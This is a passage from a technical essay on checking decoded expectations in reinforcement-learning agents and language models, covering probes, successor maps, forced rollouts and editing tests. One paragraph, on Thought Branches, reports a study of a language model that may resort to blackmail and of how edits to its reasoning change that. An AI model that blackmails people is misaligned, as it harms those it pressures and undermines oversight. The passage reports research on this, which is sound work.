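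The study used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a label from a weighted sum of a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe chose between the four directions and "never". The labels came from what the agent did in the rest of the episode. The probes were trained on 3,000 episodes and tested on 1,000 more, played on different levels.

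Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could look accurate by always predicting it. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines how often a probe is right when it predicts a label with the share of that label's squares it finds, and averaged it over the five labels. Probes given the second layer's activity at a single square scored about 0.93 for boxes and 0.86 for the agent's own steps. Probes given only the raw contents of the square scored about 0.25 and 0.23. With a 3-by-3 patch as input, the scores for boxes were 0.95 for probes given the layer's activity and 0.52 for probes given the raw contents.

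High probe scores show that the information is present, but they don't show that the agent uses it. For this reason, *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026), which probes agents for signs of an upcoming need for memory, makes only predictive claims. Bush and colleagues tested for use by changing the agent's activity. In 200 levels the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and in another 200 it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activity at squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only when the agent solved the level by the long route.

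| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random pattern | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random pattern | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random patterns of similar size worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route makes the agent less likely to take it. The trained patterns still did much better, and the decoded plan and the behaviour both changed to the long route. This is good evidence that the agent acts on the plan that the probes decode.

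Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another network of the same design and read its plan without probes. Certain channels had high activity wherever the agent or a box would later move in a given direction. Erasing the stored activity in these channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing it in the other channels cut the share by 10.5%. The researchers also tested whether changing the activity could force a different next action. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels and 82.5% with box probes. For the agent's own movements, it worked 53.2% of the time with channels and 20.7% with probes. The main findings held in four more networks.

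They also found connections that extend a path by one square in the direction of each move. These amount to part of a one-step model. An observer might one day use such a model to work out alternative policies, but the decoded plan contains only the route the network has built from it.

### The labels choose the policy

The Sokoban probes predict what the agent will do because they were trained on labels taken from its actual behaviour. With enough data and flexibility, a probe outputs the probability of each label given the activity, and that probability depends on the policy that produced the labels.

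Suppose an observer trains a probe on the agent's activity in the corridor to predict whether the agent will reach G. If the labels come from the original habit, the probe outputs 0.01 for the activity at x0. If they come from runs in which someone forces the agent right, the probe outputs 1 for the same activity, even though nothing inside the agent has changed. The second probe is accurate about "always right", but since every label is the same, it would be just as accurate if the agent had never represented that possibility. The first probe can also be accurate without reflecting anything the agent represents, which is why Bush and colleagues compared their probes with probes trained on the raw board.

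Bush and colleagues describe their labels as dependent on behaviour, and they retrained the probes for every saved version of the agent they examined. A probe trained on an earlier version would have learned the link between that version's activity and its policy.

They also removed a wall partway through some episodes to open a shorter route. The decoded plan sometimes switched to the new route and sometimes kept the old one. A decoded plan that keeps the old route may accurately reflect what the agent expects, but it would mislead anyone who took it for the best route available.

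Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same design with a language model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, decoding upcoming moves from GPT-OSS-20B's activity as it navigated grids. The model did not behave optimally, collecting a useless key in 17% of runs in one set of grids, so labels from an optimal planner would have given a different probe. Activity from before the model wrote out its reasoning held more information about the longer plan than activity from afterwards, which was more focused on the next move.

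*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trains probes to predict words that a language model will produce several positions ahead. Its labels come from greedy completions, in which the model always continues with the most likely token. Many applications instead pick tokens partly at random, so the labels reflect a different policy from the one those applications use.

### A successor map in a language model

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for a successor map that a language model builds from its prompt. They gave Llama 3 70B a sequence of 401 names from a random walk on a hidden network of three tightly linked groups, and asked it to predict each next name. They then used sparse autoencoders, which re-describe the model's activity as a set of rarely active features, to search for features that tracked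 the hidden network's structure.

The best match with the walk's successor representation had a correlation of 0.62, against 0.49 for its one-step transition matrix. Another feature tracked the error signal of temporal-difference learning, with a correlation of 0.60. Switching that feature off lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the next name from 24.3% to 18.9%. (The walk chose among about four neighbours at random, so 25% was roughly the ceiling.)

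This suggests that the model represents more than single steps, but a correlation of 0.62 is also consistent with other multi-step summaries. Llama took no actions in this task, so any successor map in its activity describes the random walk in the prompt rather than a policy of its own. Because every prompt used a random walk, the experiment can't show whether the features would change with the policy. A biased walk on the same network would test that.

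### How a habitual answer goes unnoticed

An observer can easily mistake a prediction about the agent's habitual policy for an answer about another policy. The probe's output of 0.01 for G at x0 is a valid probability and fits what anyone watching the agent would see. In new episodes under the habitual policy, the answer "it won't reach G" is correct 99% of the time. If the observer then asks about the policy "always right", the probe receives the same activity and gives the same output, and nothing in that output shows which policy it describes.

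Held-out data usually can't reveal the mistake, because they come from the same policy as the training data. The Sokoban tests used new levels but the same agent. Ruggeri and colleagues tested new first actions but kept the same policy afterwards. Only data from the alternative policy, or a forced rollout of it, would reveal the mistake.

A report of a decoded expectation should therefore state the first action, the policy assumed afterwards, the source of the data or labels, and the horizon. These details differ even among the methods described here:

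| Method | First action | Later policy | Data or labels | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yau and colleagues | Any the agent has tried | Greedy | The agent's training moves | Set by the discount |
| Van der Waa and colleagues | From the user's question | The alternative, fading into the learned policy | Simulation with a model | A chosen number of steps |
| Ruggeri and colleagues | Any the data cover | The policy under explanation | Exploratory moves | Each step up to a limit |
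| Bush and colleagues | The agent's own | The agent's own | The agent's later behaviour | Rest of the episode |
| Demircan and colleagues | The walk's own | Random walk | The prompt | Set by the discount |

For the table-based taxi agent, Yau and colleagues give a discount of 1 in the main text and 0.9 in the supplement. A visit ten moves ahead counts in full under the first and as 0.35 under the second. Without knowing which discount was used, a reader can't tell whether a faint square on the map is an unlikely destination or just a distant one.

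## Checking decoded expectations by forcing the alternative behaviour

In a *forced rollout*, an experimenter imposes the alternative actions and records where they lead. This is the most direct check on a decoded expectation because it provides data from the alternative policy, which ordinary held-out episodes lack.

### Running the check

1. Choose a state and read the decoded expectation there, before imposing anything.
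2. Restore the environment to that state, along with the agent's memory if it has one.
3. Impose the actions, drawing them from the alternative policy's probabilities if it is random.
4. At each step t, add γᵗ to the tally for the state the agent is in.
5. Repeat from the same state, average the tallies and compare them with the decoded expectation.

One run of "always right" from x0 adds 1 to the tally for x0, 0.9 to the tally for x1 and 0.81 to the tally for G. The result depends on when the experimenter releases the agent to follow its habit again:

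| What the experimenter imposes | What the runs measure | Entry for G, two turns away | Entry for G, five turns away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent's usual future | 0.0081 | 0.0000059 |
| "Right" once, then release | What follows one action | 0.081 | 0.000059 |
| "Right" twice, then release | What follows a two-move detour | 0.81 | 0.00059 |
| "Always right" throughout | What follows a new policy | 0.81 | 0.59 |

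Forcing one action and then letting the agent act on its own is an old technique for choosing moves. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) traces a line of methods that try each candidate move and then continue with the same base policy. But such a run has the same fault as the state-action map when used to forecast a new policy, because it follows the base policy after the first move.

An observer can find out what a decoded number describes by running more than one design. Suppose the observer reads 0.08 for G at x0 and takes it as a forecast for "always right". Forcing every turn gives 0.81 and forcing one turn gives about 0.081, so the number was a good forecast for a single action. A reading of 0.008 would match the unforced runs. A reading of 0.33 would match none of the designs and might come from the blend of policies in a replay buffer. The test works only for destinations where the designs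 give different results. For example, the entry for x1 is 0.9 whether the experimenter forces one right turn or all of them.

### How many runs and how many steps

The average of a destination's tallies over n runs has a standard error of s/√n, where s is the tallies' standard deviation. After one forced "right", a run adds 0.81 to G's tally one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so s is 0.243. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the entry takes 900 runs, compared with 9,900 unforced runs for the same relative precision. For "always right", one run gives the entry of 0.81, because the corridor is deterministic and the experimenter makes every choice. Importance weighting needed 9,900 recorded episodes to estimate the same entry.

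As with importance weighting, the calculated standard error is misleadingly zero if no run reaches the destination. As a rough rule, if none of n runs reaches it, the probability of a visit is below 3/n, with 95% confidence. A hundred such runs would still be consistent with an entry for G of up to 0.024.

In a world without final states, the experimenter also has to choose when to stop each run. Stopping after L steps leaves a fraction γᴸ of the total weight uncounted. Reducing that fraction to 1% takes 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 steps at γ = 0.99. *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (2023) gives 299 steps to cover 95% of the weight at γ = 0.99, which matches this formula.

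One per cent of the total can still be large compared with a single entry. At γ = 0.9 it is 0.097 visits, more than the 0.081 that the corridor runs are meant to detect. *High-confidence error estimates for learned value functions* (Sajed, Chung and White, 2018) gives a formula for the run length that keeps this error below a chosen size. Keeping the error in a map entry to at most 0.01 visits takes 66 steps at γ = 0.9 and 917 at γ = 0.99.

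The experimenter can avoid the cut-off by ending the run at random, with probability 1 − γ at each step. They count only the state where each run ended, average the counts over runs, and divide by 1 − γ. This estimate is right on average but noisy, because each run contributes a single state. *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (2020) uses the same principle to train a model that samples future states at random times instead of predicting one step ahead.

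An experimenter comparing two actions can reduce noise by giving both runs the same random events, because luck that affects both runs equally cancels out of the difference. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) use a learned model to predict what another action would have led to under the same randomness, and prove conditions under which this reduces variance without adding bias.

A check on a whole map also needs many starting states. Sajed and colleagues use a bound that requires 738 states to estimate an average error to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, if no single error can exceed 1. Each state needs its own runs, and in their tests on two small benchmark problems, tightening the accuracy from 5% to 1% raised the number per state from about 1,000 to 10,000 on one problem and from about 100,000 to a million on the other. Their cautious stopping rule typically used 10 to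 100 times more runs than necessary. Even so, earlier studies had chosen their numbers by intuition, and one used as few as ten runs per state.

### A distance and a baseline

The sum of absolute differences, used earlier to compare two maps, also measures how far a decoded row is from the observed visits. For "always right" from x0, the habit's row is 2.49 away from the observed visits, and the row for one forced "right" is 1.46 away.

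These numbers mean little without a baseline. A useful one is a reader who always reports the habit, whatever the question:

score = 1 − (distance of the decoded row from the observed visits) / (distance of the habit's row from them)

The habit reporter scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1. The row for one forced "right" is an exact answer about one action, but as a forecast of the new policy, its entry for G is ten times too low. Its score of 0.42 makes it look like a partly successful forecast. When the alternative policy is close to the habit, the habit reporter is hard to beat, as the Atari tests of SR-DICE showed. The score also becomes unstable in this case because its denominator is close to zero.

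Relative errors can also understate mistakes on small values. Sajed and colleagues divide each error by the true value plus a constant τ, to keep the ratio from becoming very large when the true value is near zero. They used τ = 1 in their experiments, where some values were in the hundreds or thousands. With that setting, an estimate of 0.0081 for a true value of 0.081 counts as an error of only 7%, compared with 80% at τ = 0.01.

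Separating impossible predictions from badly weighted ones also helps. *NashDreamer* (2026), which tests a learned model of games with hidden information, matches each predicted next state to the nearest real one. It reports the weight on predictions that match no real state, as well as the overall distance from the true probabilities. In the corridor, this would distinguish a probe that predicts a nonexistent room from one that gives G too little weight.

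### Monte Carlo checks of learned values

Most published checks compare values instead of state visits, and most let the agent follow its own policy. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, averaged a deep Q-network's value estimates over evaluation phases of 125,000 steps, then ran the best trained policy and calculated the discounted reward that followed each state it visited. The network's estimates were too high in all 49 Atari games, by varying amounts. In two games they became extreme, and the agent's scores fell as the estimates rose.

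This happens because the learner takes the maximum of noisy estimates. If ten actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.82 on average. A predictive map that bootstraps from the greedy action copies the row of whichever action the learner has overrated, so the map can contain the same error.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found the same bias in two simulated walking robots. They compared the average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return from 1,000 episodes started from states in the replay buffer. This tests the current policy from states that older policies reached. But comparing two averages cannot detect errors that cancel, such as estimates that are too high in half the states and too low in the rest.

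*Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) compared each prediction with the return that followed it, across 57 Atari games. Double DQN, which van Hasselt, Guez and Silver had proposed to reduce overestimation, still overestimated in every game but one. Training two value functions on each other's estimates reduced the overestimation in 42 games. Using entirely separate networks for the two functions reduced it further, often causing underestimation, but improved scores less than the versions with shared layers did.

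In all three studies, the returns came from the policy the values were meant to describe, so the results don't show what the agents would have predicted for any other policy.

### Agents in unfamiliar states

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) came closer to forcing an alternative. Their agent played Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player scores by tracing line segments. After 100 to 900 steps of normal play, they made the agent take 10 or 20 random actions, then let it choose its own actions again. In other tests, the agent took over partway through a game that a person or a different agent had been playing. They also changed the board to create positions that no sequence of moves could reach.

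In normal play, the agent's errors in predicting its future reward were small and roughly balanced around zero, but in the unfamiliar positions it always overestimated that reward. Filling in one line segment before the game started could cut the agent's reward by a factor of ten, even though the change, if anything, brought it closer to finishing the level.

Witty and colleagues read the value estimate at the position the agent had reached, so their experiment tested what the agent expected from following its own policy in an unfamiliar place. The equivalent test in the corridor would put the agent in x1 and compare its entry for G there, 0.09, with what it does next. That entry could be exactly right while the agent's entry for G at x0 was still 0.0081. To test what the agent expected from the detour itself, they would have needed to read the estimate before the forced actions began.

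In the comparison of predicted and actual visits described earlier, Farebrother and colleagues imposed a chosen policy throughout. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, which leaves less than 0.01% of the discount weight uncounted at γ = 0.99. On one maze task, they also varied the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), from 5 to 100 steps. The errors of their improved models hardly grew, while those of the basic versions grew until they were nearly 10,000 times larger. A model can pass this check at a short horizon and still fail it badly at a long one.

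### Resumed language models and simulated consequences

When a language model solves a problem on its own, its state is the text so far, so restoring it is easy. *VinePPO* (2024) takes a value network trained to predict whether a model's reasoning will succeed and compares its predictions with the success rate of 256 continuations from each step. The share of predictions within 0.05 of the observed rate rose during training, but only to 65%. Some of the misses are sampling noise. With 256 runs, the standard error of a success rate near one half is 0.03, so even a perfect predictor would miss about one time in ten.

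An agent that acts on an outside system is harder to resume. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) tests a language model that repairs faults in an emulated computer network. Each resumption meant rebuilding the network, putting the faults back and replaying the recorded actions. The researchers ran 544 continuations, four from each state. Of the 102 states that came just before an action under test, the agent never completed the repair from 85 and always completed it from 16, so for most actions the success rate was the same before and after. An unchanged rate doesn't show that an action was harmless or useless, because the rate depends on what this particular agent does next. If the agent can't finish the repair, a good step won't raise the rate. Four runs per state are also very few, as an agent with a 20% chance of success would fail all four 41%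 of the time.

The contrastive explanations of van der Waa and colleagues look like forced rollouts but differ in two ways. If the rules of the world aren't given, the method learns a model of them, so the consequences it reports are predictions that need checking themselves. The method also keeps the agent's own way of selecting actions instead of imposing the user's actions literally, because van der Waa and colleagues wanted the explanation to show behaviour the agent might produce. The simulated agent might therefore turn back at x1, and the user would never see G.

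Showing people the consequences of other behaviour does not guarantee that they understand the agent better. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, found that complete descriptions of a policy generally worked better than contrastive ones when they were the same length or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. In the user study for *ACTER* (2024), people preferred explanations built on alternative action sequences, but those explanations did not make them better at diagnosing and correcting failures.

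### When forcing fails or misleads

Some environments can't be reset exactly. An experimenter can return a real robot to roughly the same place but not to the same state, and replaying its recorded actions works only if chance events also repeat. The remaining option is to estimate the result from existing data with importance weights, which requires the data to include the actions the alternative policy would take.

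Even in a simulator, restoring a saved copy can give the wrong answer if part of the state is hidden. Suppose the door to G is locked in half of all episodes, and the agent can't tell until it tries the handle. Given what the agent has seen at x0, the right forecast for "always right" is 0.405. In a saved copy, the door is already either locked or unlocked, so the runs from it all give 0 or all give 0.81, with a standard error of zero either way.

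Jiang (2025), in *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States*, explains that a proper reset must resample the hidden facts according to their probabilities given everything observed so far. One exact method is to simulate from the beginning and keep only the runs that match the observations, but the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the history. If half the runs match at each step, a 20-step history takes about a million attempts. Approximate methods need less computation, but Jiang shows that choosing between them is difficult, because one that predicts the next observation correctly can still give wrong values over a longer run.

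Memory can distort the check once the experimenter releases the agent, because the agent's later choices may depend on what it remembers doing. Suppose a network has learned from equal numbers of episodes to imitate two people in the corridor, one who goes right 10% of the time and one who goes right 90%. After one "right" it is probably imitating the second person, so it goes right again with probability 0.82. But if the experimenter forced the first turn, that turn is no evidence about whom to imitate, and the probability should be 0.5. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such mistakes delusions, and argues that a sequence model must treat its actions as interventions instead of evidence. In the corridor, the mistake raises the entry for G after one forced turn from 0.405 to 0.6642. Imposing the policy throughout avoids the problem, because the agent's memory then can't affect where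 it goes.

Forced steps can also have too little effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) inserts sentences into a language model's reasoning in scenarios where the model might resort to blackmail. Sentences the model had not produced in that context changed its decisions very little, and it often ignored or quickly overwrote them. Replacements obtained by resampling the model's own reasoning had much larger effects, and for some kinds of sentence they eliminated blackmail. An experimenter could likewise rerun the corridor agent until it goes right by itself, which takes ten attempts on average. But with the network that imitates two people, this would mostly select runs where it was already imitating the second person.

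Other agents may react to the forced behaviour. The enemies in Witty and colleagues' game normally followed a timetable, so nothing the player did could alter their movements. If a guard instead locked G after seeing the agent go there a few times, a single forced run would give 0.81, but an agent that adopted "always right" permanently would soon find the door locked. To predict the effect of a lasting change, the experimenter would have to let the other agents adapt, and reset their memories between tests.

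Finally, some actions are too dangerous to force. If there may be a pit beyond x1, an experimenter should not send a real robot there to check. Existing data are unlikely to cover the pit either, so the experimenter has to use a simulation, and its results are only as accurate as its model of the pit.

### Testing faithfulness by editing the expectation

A forced rollout tests whether a decoded expectation is accurate, but not whether it is faithful to the agent. If the probe gives 0.0081 for "always right" and the runs give 0.81, the probe may have decoded the agent's expectation incorrectly, or the expectation itself may be wrong. Witty and colleagues didn't face this ambiguity because they used the value estimates that the agent itself acted on, but an observer with a separately trained probe does. A match between the probe and the runs is also ambiguous, since the probe could have learned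 the corridor's layout itself.

To test faithfulness, the experimenter can change the decoded content inside the agent and see whether its behaviour changes to match, as Bush and colleagues did with Sokoban plans. The corridor allows a more precise test. With a reward of 1 at home and 2 at G, an agent using the habit's map values x1 at 0.99 and goes home. If the experimenter raises the entry for G in x1's row from 0.09 to 0.11 and lowers the entry for home by the same amount, x1 becomes worth 1.01 and the agent should go right. An edit of the same size in the other direction should not change its behaviour. The agent should switch when the entry for G passes 0.1, and if it does, it is very likely using the number the observer decoded.

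An edit that fails to change behaviour is harder to interpret, since the agent may not use that content for this choice or may keep a second copy elsewhere. Yau and colleagues' belief maps would fail every such test, because the agent never uses them. Large edits can change behaviour merely by disrupting the network, pushing it into a state it would never reach by itself. Small edits with a predicted threshold for changing behaviour, tested alongside random edits of the same size, make disruption a less likely explanation.

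Suppose the probe reads 0.09 for G at x1, forcing the agent right from there gives 0.9, and the agent switches at the predicted point. Then the probe has read the map correctly, and 0.09 is the agent's expectation under its usual behaviour. If the edits have no effect, the observer has no grounds for attributing the error to the agent.
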